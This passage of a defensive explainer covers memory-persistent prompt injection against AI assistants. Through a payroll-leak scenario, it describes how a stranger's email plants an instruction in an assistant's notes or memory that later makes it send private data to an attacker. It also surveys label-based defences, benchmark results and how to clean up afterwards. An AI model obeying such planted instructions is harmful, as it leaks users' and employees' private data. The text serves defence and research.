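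The operator wrote Aleph's instruction openly and for an understandable purpose, so it is not an attack. But such text affects later sessions much like a memory that loads by default, except that it sits on the operator's side and the operator can rewrite it. A hostile operator, or someone who had broken into the operator's systems, could put an instruction there instead of hiding it in an email and hoping the assistant opened it.

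A tool's description can also change while the tool's name, scope and label stay the same. PromptArmor gives the invented example of a description that first prohibits the model from using the tool with sensitive data and is later changed to require the model to use it every time.

### Approving the later changes

An approval covers a connector as it was when approved, so whether it still protects the user after an update depends on how the assistant's provider handles changes. OpenAI has changed its rules on this. A thread on its developer forum, *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, quotes an earlier rule that required developers to resubmit a published app for review before changing its tools' names or descriptions. Under the current rules in *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans each published server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks.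 If a check flags a change, an existing tool keeps its previous description, and a new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it.

This is a real safeguard that an administrator who relies only on PromptArmor's figures would miss. It makes updates faster than under the old rule, but Ruth doesn't approve them, and the automated checks don't account for why her firm wanted the connector.

OpenAI gives business customers more control over custom servers they connect. ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of the tools and inputs that the administrator approved. New tools stay off by default, and the administrator can compare changed definitions with the old ones before accepting the changes. But ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that a server needs review, so they may learn of a change only when a tool stops working.

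The program behind a tool can change after the tool's definition is frozen. According to an answer in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, the stored list of tools is fixed at submission, but every call still goes to the developer's live server. A tool named "search notes" can therefore start keeping a copy of each query without any visible change.

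For apps in the directory, administrators can decide in advance whether ChatGPT enables all new tools, only those that read data, or none. Enabling all of them is convenient but gives administrators the least control. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, if an administrator selects all read and write actions for an app, ChatGPT also selects the setting that enables every future action, so the administrator approves tools that don't exist yet.

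Ruth's firm could set a firmer limit through its Google Workspace account. *Gmail (OAuth flow)*, a setup guide from the software company enprivacy, explains that the account's administrator can restrict an app to named scopes, such as gmail.readonly. If the connector later gained a tool for sending mail, Google would refuse the request even if Ruth had clicked through a new consent screen. New tools for reading mail and rewritten instructions to the model would still take effect, because neither needs a wider scope.

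## Permission rules that take earlier sessions into account

Ruth's scopes permit everything the assistant does in the May session. The harm comes from combining these permissions with text from a stranger. Two rules published in 2025 limit such combinations.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an assistant three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the assistant fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft. A mailbox can supply all three by itself, since it holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and sends mail. Willison notes that vendors usually fix a reported leak by blocking the route the data took. This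 doesn't protect people who combine connectors from different companies, because no vendor controls the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
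- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and can't be split off into a new session with a fresh context, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant could give up A by reading only mail from trusted senders, or B by working in a test environment without real data. It could also limit C by writing only to trusted recipients, or by sending a draft only after a person has checked it.

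The trifecta covers only data theft, whereas property C also covers an assistant that deletes files or changes records. Willison (2025) welcomed this extension in *New prompt injection papers*. In a later addition, he objected that Meta's diagram marked the pair of A and C as safe, although untrusted input can do harm if the agent can change things, even when it has no access to private data. An assistant that reads a stranger's email and updates Ruth's notes has this pair.

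### Two sessions with two properties each

Suppose the March session can read only the firm's enquiries inbox, which contains nothing private, and can write to the notes folder. The May session can read the notes and the payroll file, and can send mail.

| | A: untrusted input | B: private data | C: changes or communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Yes, the stranger's email | No | Yes, writes the note |
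| May | Apparently not, since the notes are Ruth's own | Yes, the payroll file | Yes, sends mail |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each session complies with the Rule of Two, yet the stranger's instruction still gets from the inbox to the payroll data, and the data leaks. Meta counts properties within a session and restarts the count with a fresh context, which removes the March conversation but leaves the note in place.

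One of Meta's other examples does use information from outside the session. An internal coding agent with properties B and C checks who wrote each source before reading it. This check would probably accept Ruth's note, because the file's history names her as the editor.

A stricter rule could give each session the properties of every earlier session that wrote to a store the new session reads. But after a week of ordinary work, almost all of Ruth's sessions would have property A, even those that read only notes she had typed herself. A useful rule needs a record for each item rather than for each session.

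Another option is to remove the same capability from all sessions, so that each session's history matters less. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison describes in a June 2026 post, limits outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It does not stop hostile text from affecting an answer, so the scaffolding supplier's false account number could still reach Ruth's list of payments. OpenAI's head of security says the mode removes some functions and isn't meant for everyone.

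### How a label travels

An information-flow label is a mark such as "untrusted" or "private" that stays with data as it is copied or summarised. A session takes the labels of everything it reads, and a store takes the labels of whatever a session writes to it. With L for a label, s for the session and x for an item in a store,

reading x: L(s) ← L(s) ⊔ L(x)

writing to x: L(x) ← L(x) ⊔ L(s)

The symbol ⊔ means combining two labels so that the result keeps the restrictions of both. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses labels with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and the combined label is untrusted if either original label is. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data, and the combined label keeps only the people on both lists.

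Suppose that Ruth, her site manager and the accountant may read the notes, and only Ruth and the accountant may read the payroll file. The labels then develop like this:

| Step | What gets the label | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March session reads the stranger's email | The March session | Untrusted | Anyone |
| It writes the line to the notes | The notes | Untrusted | Ruth, site manager, accountant |
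| May session reads the notes | The May session | Untrusted | Ruth, site manager, accountant |
| It reads the payroll file | The May session | Untrusted | Ruth, accountant |

Under the Rule of Two, the label on the notes gives the May session property A, so it now has all three properties and needs supervision to send any email. Kim and colleagues use a more precise check, which lets data leave if the session is trusted or the recipient is a permitted reader. An email to the stranger's new address meets neither condition, so the software blocks it or asks Ruth. The message to the accountant can go out without asking her. Its contents could still be wrong, because the check concerns only who receives the data.

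If the notes had lost their label between March and May, the session would have counted as trusted, and the same check would have let it send the payroll figures to any address.

The exception for trusted sessions also lets through the email about the fertility clinic, since no outsider influenced it. A stricter policy would require every recipient to be a permitted reader, whether or not the session is trusted. Kim and colleagues say their system can enforce this policy, but expect it to need more approvals for harmless tasks.

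### CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

Three systems from 2025 put rules of this kind into ordinary software, so that they hold even if a hostile text persuades the model.

CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier two-model pattern. One model has the tools but never sees untrusted data, and the other reads untrusted data but has no tools (*Language-Based Agent Control*, 2026). In CaMeL, the first model translates the user's request into a program (Girrens and Wang, *SPA*, 2026). An email that the program opens later cannot add a step to it.

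The email can still supply a value, so if the program copies an account number from the scaffolding supplier's email to the payments list, the fraudster's number ends up there without any hidden instruction. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that uses these records. The policies can be very exact, but somebody has to write a correct one for each tool. *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that without policies, CaMeL still separates the two models but doesn't check how data flows.

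FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, keeps one label for everything its planning model has seen and checks each tool call against that label. As *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes, FIDES also labels individual variables, which the model can leave hidden until it needs them. An email that stays hidden in a variable does not make the whole context untrusted.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover cases where private data determines which action the agent takes. Suppose an assistant sends a harmless greeting only if a particular salary is above £50,000. A recipient who knows this rule can tell from the greeting that the salary is above £50,000, even though the message doesn't mention it.

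Progent checks tool calls against written rules and blocks any that the rules do not permit. The rules can restrict a tool's arguments, much like OpenAI's parameter constraints. A rule that allows mail only to the firm's own domain would stop the May leak without using any information from March. But if the rule has to allow new addresses, the check must also take into account who supplied the address.

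Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted injections. It resets the agent after each task, so it can't test whether an instruction saved in one session works in a later one. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a case from another benchmark, TaintBench, that spans two sessions. On the first day, an attacker gets the agent to save a confidential financial forecast in its memory. On the fourth day, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the saved forecast to write it. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, saves its tracking data in the first session and restores it in the second.

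### Labels that outlast a session

According to *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), FIDES enforces labels while the agent plans but does not keep them when the model writes a summary into memory, which is the step that matters for Ruth's notes. Several systems from 2026 try to keep the labels at that step.

In Girrens and Wang's example of their system, SPA, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and save its details, which include an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. SPA's planning model receives only a description of the saved details, not their contents, and must write the complete plan before any tool runs. Software then works out which labels would reach each step. Loading the details restores their untrusted label, so the plan fails if the payment tool requires trusted input. Steps that depend on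 a condition also take the condition's label, which covers the greeting that reveals a salary.

To test this, the researchers split 97 AgentDojo tasks into two to five requests each. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

| Setting | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single request, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
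| Several requests, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks. In the single-request tests, the label checks prevented the remaining four successes in 949 attack runs, and the share of tasks completed fell by 24 percentage points. In the tests with several requests, at least two of the remaining "successes" were runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan, so the true attack success rate may well be zero. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack mostly targets fresh tool results and hardly tests delayed ones. The experiment therefore measures how labels affect task completion much better than it measures how well they protect against attacks.

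MemLineage tracks how memories derive from one another. Each entry has a cryptographic signature from its writer and a weighted list of the earlier entries that influenced it. If a chain of strong enough links leads back to an outside source, the agent can still recall the entry but can't base a sensitive action on it. A signature alone wouldn't help with Ruth's notes, because the assistant did write the line.

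Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of attack in a fixed simulation that made no calls to a live model. Signatures alone stopped one kind, and MemLineage stopped all three. They also ran six banking cases from AgentDojo with a live model. When the agent was deliberately configured to be vulnerable, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. In the ordinary configuration, one of the six succeeded without a defence. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

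Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, is a command line that agents use to run programs, edit files and contact servers. It stores each label with the file on disk, so the label remains after a new conversation or a restart. While a command runs, Flowsh observes which files it opens and which servers it contacts. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave.

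The researchers gave the agent, running GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 office and programming tasks, some of which span two sessions, and built 19 attacks on them. They assumed that the attacker could dictate the model's output as soon as hostile text reached it. All 51 attack runs succeeded against an unrestricted agent, and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh without any human approval. Because of this assumption, a cleverer email would not change the result, as it could in tests that depend on the model's own resistance.

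### Stores that the label system does not control

Each system can preserve only the labels on data that it handles itself, and has to make an assumption about everything else.

| System | What keeps its label | What it assumes about other sources |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Values in the program it runs | The policies for each tool are correct |
| FIDES | The agent's context and variables | Tool results arrive with correct labels |
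| SPA | Results that SPA has saved | The administrator has set a correct minimum label for each tool's results |
| MemLineage | Entries in the agent's memory | Web pages, outside documents and messages from other agents are untrusted, and results from audited tools are partly trusted |
| Flowsh | Files on the user's computer | A default label suits unlabelled files, one label suits everything from a server, and the user's other programs are trustworthy |

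Ruth's notes are in Google Drive, so they leave the assistant's system in March and return through a connector in May. If the administrator has only one setting for the whole Drive connector, choosing "trusted" lets the stranger's line come back without its label, while choosing "untrusted" also marks the payroll file and everything Ruth has typed herself as untrusted. The assistant's provider could keep its own list of files and labels, but it would miss a paragraph that a colleague copied into another document, and a second company's assistant couldn't access the list.

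Flowsh has the same problem with GitHub, a site where many people publish code, because it gives all data from one server the same label. In their tests, Kim and colleagues used a separate program to label each response from the connectors, which were linked to simulated services. They suggest that trusted services could supply more exact labels themselves.

Confidentiality labels may be easier to obtain than integrity labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* proposes deriving them from the access lists that services already keep. Google's sharing settings show that only Ruth and the accountant can open the payroll file, but not who first wrote a sentence in Ruth's notes.

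### When almost everything becomes restricted

The main objection to labels is that they accumulate. Suppose Ruth's assistant reads one supplier's email on Monday and updates the notes. The notes are now untrusted, and so is every session that opens them. On Tuesday, one of these sessions writes a schedule, and on Wednesday another uses it to draft a budget. By the end of the month, most of the firm's working documents are untrusted, even if the email contributed only a delivery date.

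Confidentiality labels accumulate in the same way. If a session reads one file that only Ruth and the accountant may read and another that only Ruth and a client may read, only Ruth may read anything based on both. The assistant then needs special permission to send the accountant a summary of the two, even if the summary contains nothing about the client. Researchers call this buildup label creep, and it happens because reading and writing can only add restrictions.

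*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to language models. When a model combines text from several sources, there is no reliable way yet to tell which sources influenced the answer, so a cautious system has to give the answer the labels of every source.

The results for Flowsh show which tasks suffer:

| What the task has to read | Completed with ideal approvals | Completed without approvals |
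|---|---|---|
| Only trusted, public data | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted data, some of it private | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Public data, some of it untrusted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Both untrusted and private data | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The agent completed every task that involved only one kind of risk. Without approvals, it completed 22.2% of the runs that mixed untrusted and private data. Such mixed tasks are the most typical of an office assistant, since answering a customer usually means reading an outsider's email and looking something up in the firm's files.

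Two problems contribute to label creep. Sometimes a label spreads even though no information did. Flowsh, for example, counts a file as read as soon as a command opens it, even if the command never reads the contents. More exact tracking can reduce this problem. In other cases, untrusted information does determine the action and the user wants it to, as when paying an invoice that arrived by email. Better tracking cannot make that invoice trusted. Girrens and Wang found that this kind of flow explains most of SPA's rejected plans.

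### More exact tracking

*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the others. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of unnecessary labels with an episode miss rate of 3.9%, and almost all attacks kept their labels. A small miss rate matters more when data passes through many sessions, because later sessions can't restore a lost label. If each of 20 sessions had an independent 3.9% chance of missing a real flow, the chance of at least one miss would be 55%, though few of these misses would involve an attack.

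MemLineage has a similar trade-off in its threshold for strong links. In one simulation, Ouyang and Hou assumed that the weight of a link starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further rewriting. At the K-th step it is

0.9 × 0.7ᴷ⁻¹

which gives 0.9 for the first step and about 0.22 for the fifth. A threshold of 0.30 would catch the stranger's line in Ruth's notes but miss it after four more rewritings. They recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 if a memory may go through five steps. A lower threshold also keeps more weak links, and with them more of the unnecessary labels.

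### Separate stores and agents

A firm can also keep trusted and untrusted material apart. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of agents carrying out tasks with up to 20 tool calls. Each agent permanently kept the labels of everything it received. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran while the agent carried one.

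This share fell when they gave all the sensitive tools to a few agents instead of distributing them at random, and when they used more agents. Ruth could have one agent handle payroll and another read the mail, so that the mail agent's labels would not automatically reach the payroll agent.

Direct connections between agents also helped, because data that passes through an intermediary leaves its label there. With four sensitive calls out of 20, routing all messages through one central agent was about five percentage points worse than the ideal arrangement. Gemini's orchestrator has a similar central position. But somebody has to monitor the connections, and if every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 and 20 agents have 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the spread, since some remained even in the ideal arrangement. Their simulation used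 no language models or real work, so it shows the direction of these effects better than their size.

Labeling smaller units of storage helps in a similar way. Flowsh gives each file one label, so a single line from an email makes a file of 200 notes untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory separately, which would leave the other 199 notes usable. However, a session that loads all 200 into its context still takes the label of the least trusted one.

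The main drawback of separation is that Ruth often wants the assistant to combine information. If the payroll agent can't read notes from the mail, it can't account for extra hours that a worker has written to report.

### Structured fields

Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields and setting separate requirements for each argument of a tool. For the weekly cost summary, the figures might have to come from the payroll file and the recipient from Ruth's own contacts, while a comment could come from an email. The untrusted comment would then no longer block the whole message. MemLineage can also replace an attacker's value with an authorised one, such as the accountant's address, if a trusted record contains one.

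A fixed format also leaves less room for instructions. If only a date passes from the mail session to the payroll session, a stranger can't use it to ask for a copy of the salaries. But the date may be wrong, and a correctly formatted account number may belong to a fraudster. SPA therefore keeps the untrusted label on values that its isolated model has extracted from a text. Fixed formats protect better against hidden commands than against false facts, which were the most successful attacks in XSPI-Bench.

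Someone also has to define the fields and their rules for every tool. This is feasible for payments and calendar entries, but difficult for meeting notes, which people keep because they don't know what will matter.

### Human endorsement

A person can also lift a restriction. Endorsement makes untrusted data trusted after a check, and declassification allows the release of private data. *PerMIT* (2026) lets untrusted memory become trusted only if the system displays it and someone confirms it. The system then copies exactly the displayed text into a new trusted entry and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. Ruth could therefore confirm the delivery date without approving a sentence further down in the same email.

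The protection then depends on her decision, and people approve requests too readily. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users accept about 93% of permission requests in Claude Code. Willison reports on a controlled study by Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automated check would have blocked 89% of these commands.

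Labels can make approval more useful by reducing the number of requests. With Flowsh, the agent asked 1.2 times per completed office task, compared with 6.7 times for an agent without restrictions that had to request approval for every call whose safety it could not guarantee. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack. However, the approver in these tests never made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether real users decide better with the information Flowsh provides. To endorse the scaffolding supplier's new account number properly, Ruth would have to telephone the supplier, because the text on the screen may look normal.

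### Narrower tasks

If tasks with only one kind of risk can run without approvals, Ruth could use one session to read the mail and another to prepare the payroll. Meta describes a similar switch within a single session, in which an agent first browses the internet and then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The division helps only if no untrusted text passes between the sessions. If the first session leaves a note for the second, the note keeps its "untrusted" label, and the second session again mixes untrusted and private data. For example, if a client emails to ask how much last week's labour cost, Ruth could read the email herself and ask a payroll session for the total without giving it the client's message. This is safer than letting the assistant handle the whole request, but Ruth still has to do some of the work she connected the assistant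 to avoid.

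## Checking, recalling and deleting stored content

An assistant that handles both mail and payroll will probably store some text from strangers. Software can check that text before the assistant saves it, when a later session recalls it, and before the assistant acts on it. If these checks fail, someone has to find the text and delete it.

### An instruction that waits for a sensitive subject

In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested checks at all three points on a simulated email assistant. In their attack, the user asks about the inbox, the assistant reads a hostile email, and the email's instruction enters memory. The instruction has no effect until the user mentions money, health, a legal matter, tax or an identity document, perhaps weeks later. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. Ruth might trigger the attack by typing in an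 employee's salary and asking a question about tax. An attack counts as successful only if all the personal details in the message reach the attacker.

The researchers gave the assistant one of four memory designs:

- a list of saved facts, which the assistant updates with a tool and which loads in full at every turn
- Mem0, an open-source system in which a separate model extracts facts from the conversation and a search returns the ten most relevant
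- a searchable archive of past conversations in pieces of 512 characters, of which the system loads the best eight matches
- the running history of all conversations, which loses its oldest part when it becomes too long

A program refined the hostile emails. In each round it wrote eight variations of promising emails and tried each on a fresh copy of the assistant. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. The program stopped at a perfect score or after 40 rounds. It ran separately for each subject, memory design and defence, so the attacker could adapt to the defence. The researchers then tested the best email on four cases with different wording and personal details. With five subjects and three repetitions, each figure below comes from 60 runs.

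The table shows the attack success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro when 100 harmless sessions separated the hostile email from the sensitive question. The last column is the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task with the searchable archive.

| Defence | List | Mem0 | Archive | History | Ordinary tasks, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Save only the user's messages | Not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% | 89% |
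| Save nothing after reading mail | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 71% |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | Not applicable | 89% |
| Send nothing after reading mail or memories based on it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

Without a defence, the attack success rate was high right after the planting and did not decline steadily over the 100 sessions. It depended on which conversations came in between. When the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions 20 times with the running history, the attack always worked in 14 orderings and worked much less often in the other six.

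Without defences, attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 15% of runs with the list, 60% with the history, 80% with the archive and 85% with Mem0. The defences reduced all of these rates to zero, except that the length limit left 15% with the archive. The researchers tested the larger GPT-5 only with emails refined against GPT-5-mini. These succeeded in 70% of runs with the archive, 35% with the history, 5% with the list and none with Mem0. Emails refined against GPT-5 itself would probably have succeeded more often.

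### Before a write

The simplest check is to save only what the user typed. When Ruth asks for a summary of her mail, the software saves her question to memory but not the emails or the assistant's answer. This cannot protect the list, because the assistant writes to it directly and a hostile email could make it do so. It also wouldn't help if Ruth pasted the scaffolding supplier's email into the chat, because the text would then be part of her message.

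This check mainly breaks tasks that depend on the assistant's earlier suggestions. With the archive, success on such tasks fell from 95% to 25% for Gemini and from 100% to 0% for GPT-5-mini. Ruth, for example, couldn't ask on Thursday for changes to a schedule the assistant had proposed on Monday. Most other tasks still worked. With Mem0, Gemini improved by 42 percentage points on two kinds of task, apparently because the assistant's own replies had cluttered the memory.

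Another check lets the assistant save things until it opens the inbox, then turns off saving for the rest of the session. OpenAI's former ban on using memory after a connector in the same chat was similar, and ZombieAgent got around it with a file the victim had shared. In Das and colleagues' tests, attacks could arrive only through the inbox, and at most 5% succeeded. Gemini also leaked data in 5% of runs when it had no memory, presumably because it read the hostile email again, so the remaining successes may not have involved memory.

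The drawback is that the assistant forgets everything from the rest of that session, including what the user says. If Ruth asks for her unread mail and then mentions that the accountant is away until Monday, the assistant will not remember it. The assistant failed completely at both kinds of test task that relied on facts from such a session.

A write check can also exclude particular kinds of content. According to Anthropic, Claude never saves financial account numbers to memory, even if the user asks. Claude should therefore not save the scaffolding supplier's false account number there, however ordinary the email looks. The rule would not stop Claude from saving a false email address for the accountant, and it does not apply to a notes folder in Google Drive.

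### At recall

The 80-character limit applies when the assistant saves an entry, but it is meant to disrupt recall. A planted instruction has to specify both when to act and what to do. If the software splits it into short pieces, a search about tax may return the piece that mentions tax without the piece that specifies where to send the message. In a small sample, successful hostile emails averaged more than five times the limit.

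The length limit helped with the archive and Mem0 but had no effect on Gemini with the list. The refined attacks used instructions short enough to fit, and the list loads in full rather than through a search that could miss part of it. The limit also cuts off the ends of legitimate entries, which caused smaller losses across many kinds of task.

Software could also check at recall whether an entry still applies. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a PDF with a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date and uses them for an invoice in July. A check for expired entries would catch this only if the agent had saved the date. Screening the wording alone is also weak at recall, since even the best guardrail in XSPI-Bench missed most planted texts when they came back from the store.

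### Before an action

The only defence that reached 0% for both models and all four memory designs blocks the final step, sending the email. It applies the labels described in the previous section in their simplest form:

1. A session becomes tainted when it reads the inbox or recalls a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Everything a tainted session saves is tainted as well.
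4. A tainted session cannot send, reply to or forward email.

Das and colleagues prove that the two-session attack cannot succeed under these rules. The planted memory came from a session that had read the inbox, so the memory is tainted by rule 3. Recalling it taints the later session by rule 1, and rule 4 bars a tainted session from sending email.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it assumes that the software tracks every flow. The proof would not cover Ruth's notes if they came back from Google Drive without their label. It also covers only sending, so a false account number could still appear on her list of payments.

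Under this policy, the assistant cannot answer an email it has just read, even if Ruth dictates the reply word for word. Two of the seven kinds of task fell to zero, which matches the average of 71%, or five sevenths. The average may be too high, because a third kind, described as replying with a mixture of inbox content and older facts, should also fail under the same rules.

The best compromise depends on what people do with the assistant. The researchers compared options for the searchable archive by weighting the tasks to match different users. Turning off saving once the assistant had read mail came out best for users who mostly want things remembered, and saving only the user's own messages was better for those who mostly handle email.

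A product can also ask the user for permission instead of blocking the action. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists four answers to such a request: "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". If Ruth chooses "Allow for this chat", she may be approving actions the assistant will take after reading emails she hasn't seen yet.

Few testers in Anthropic's study refused even a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that people may not reliably notice dangerous requests. The study was about programming, and an email to an unknown address may be easier to recognise than a harmful command. But Ruth would have to read the recipient's address every time, including on the many days when nothing is wrong.

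### How well agents repair their own memory

Chen and colleagues studied both the harm caused by planted content and its removal. They built 310 cases from office work, daily life, and programming and science, and ran them on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. In each case, the agent first works on a task that contains a malicious rule. If it saves the rule, the researchers use one copy of the resulting memory in an ordinary task where the rule could do harm, and another in a session where the agent has to check its memory for unsafe content.

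| Stage | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The malicious rule is in memory | 84.2% |
| A later session recalls it | 76.1% |
| The agent also adopts it | 53.7% |
| The harm also appears in an outside service's records | 50.3% |

The largest drop came after recall, when the model had the rule in its context but did not follow it. The first figure is too high to apply to emails from strangers, because in 135 of the 310 cases the malicious text arrived in the user's own messages. In the case the paper prints in detail, the task even includes an instruction for the agent to save the rule to long-term memory.

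The agents were asked to compare their memory with the authoritative documents in their workspace, correct or delete only what was unsafe, and keep the rest. The request didn't identify the planted rule. In the cases that had one, the agents removed or neutralised it 86.3% of the time, but they preserved all the legitimate memories in only 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. For Ruth, a careless clean-up might delete the supplier's delivery times and agreed prices along with the false account number.

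The share of cases with both results varied widely:

| Agent and memory | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, its own files | 46.3% | 70.2% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, A-MEM | 87.6% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| Hermes, its own files | 37.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Hermes, A-MEM | 21.2% | 48.9% | 24.0% |

A-MEM, which stores memories as linked notes, gave the best results on OpenClaw and some of the worst on Hermes. A buyer who knows only an assistant's model or only its memory system therefore can't judge how well it will clean up stored content. The researchers ran each case only once per combination, and their AI judge agreed with two human annotators on 90.6% and 91.8% of a sample. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap between 93.3% and 24.0% is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

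Removal works well once someone knows exactly what to remove. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the planted entry from the store and rerunning the search and the answer made more than 90% of the poisoned answers clean.

### Why deleting one entry may not be enough

In Ruth's case, the stranger's line was in an email and then in the notes, and it may also be in a chat transcript, a saved memory and a budget that the assistant drafted from the notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes deletion as a cascade that has to reach logs, summaries, search indexes, caches, shared memories and saved procedures. A system can follow this cascade only if it has recorded which item came from which. Merging many sources into one summary often destroys that record.

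*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could still recall deleted content when one copy remained. The agent received a secret code in a message, which the system copied into a summary. The researchers then deleted the message but left the summary, and asked for the code. The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in about two thirds of cases, while a matching agent that had never received the code never did.

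This result is not very surprising, because the summary repeated the message word for word. In another experiment, the code survived only as three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them, so a search for the full code would have found nothing. Three small models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

The researchers then deleted every summary based on the original message and rebuilt it from the remaining sources. After that, they recovered no secrets in the settings they tested. This required a complete record of each summary's sources, which the benchmark keeps by design. They also tried a filter that stops the assistant from saving the exact secret again. It worked for new writes but could not remove what was already in memory. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes keeping a record of sources in a program between the user and the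 model. The program can then delete a message and everything derived from it, with some loss of usefulness.

Some private facts survive without any copy. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations. A secret about one person might follow from a contract that names a firm, a filing that names the firm's owner, and a dinner booking that names the owner's spouse. Let D be the messages that state the secret, and let each S be a smallest possible set of other messages from which it follows. A deletion X is sufficient if

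D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

Deletion has to remove every direct statement and break every chain of evidence in at least one place. Besides the direct statements, this meant removing three messages on average and never more than five.

When the researchers deleted only the messages that stated the secret, a model could still work it out from what remained in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the memory system and model. They then let a model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty that a search had suggested. Ten was twice the most that any secret required, yet 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable. The search often missed the messages that needed deleting because they shared no wording with the request.

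If Ruth deletes the memory about her Thursdays at the fertility clinic, a parking receipt and an email from a consultant's secretary may still reveal them. The stranger's instruction to send reports to a particular address is harder to reconstruct once the address has been deleted from every store.

### Cleaning up after the payroll leak

Suppose Ruth discovers in June that the weekly cost summaries have been going to a stranger. She should first disconnect the mail and file connectors and stop any scheduled tasks so that the assistant can't read or send anything more. In Gemini, she should disconnect Google Workspace itself. Turning off the Keep activity setting also makes Workspace unavailable, but Google warns that turning the setting back on restores the earlier connections.

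Pausing memory is better than erasing it at this stage, because the entries may show how the attack worked. Claude's pause option keeps existing memories without using them, while reset deletes them permanently. Ruth should also save the original email and the line from the notes somewhere the assistant cannot read. Her sent mail will show which figures left the firm. Deleting the line from the notes won't recall those figures, so she has to tell the people whose pay was included.

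To find copies, Ruth can search for the stranger's address in her mail, notes, other files, calendar and chats, and in the assistant's memory. The address is a better search term than the original sentence, which the assistant may have rephrased. She then has to check the documents the assistant wrote from the notes since March, because some may contain the supposed practice without the address. Pasting the hostile sentence into a normal chat to ask where it came from creates another copy.

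A record of origin would make this search much shorter. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways to repair a memory with 30 planted entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. This method failed when the hostile instruction was part of a legitimate memory from a trusted source. None of the automatic methods that spared the rest of the memory could remove such an instruction, so memorywire's recovery tool sets these entries aside for a person to review. Ruth's notes are entries of this kind, because the file history lists her as the editor.

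She therefore has to remove the line from the notes by hand, keeping the rest, delete the related memories and chats, and rewrite any summary that used the line. If she edits the notes first, a session that finds an old summary could copy the line back into them. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes a system that withdraws everything derived from a deleted source and then releases only the replacements that pass a check. Ruth can do the same by keeping the assistant disconnected until she has corrected all the documents.

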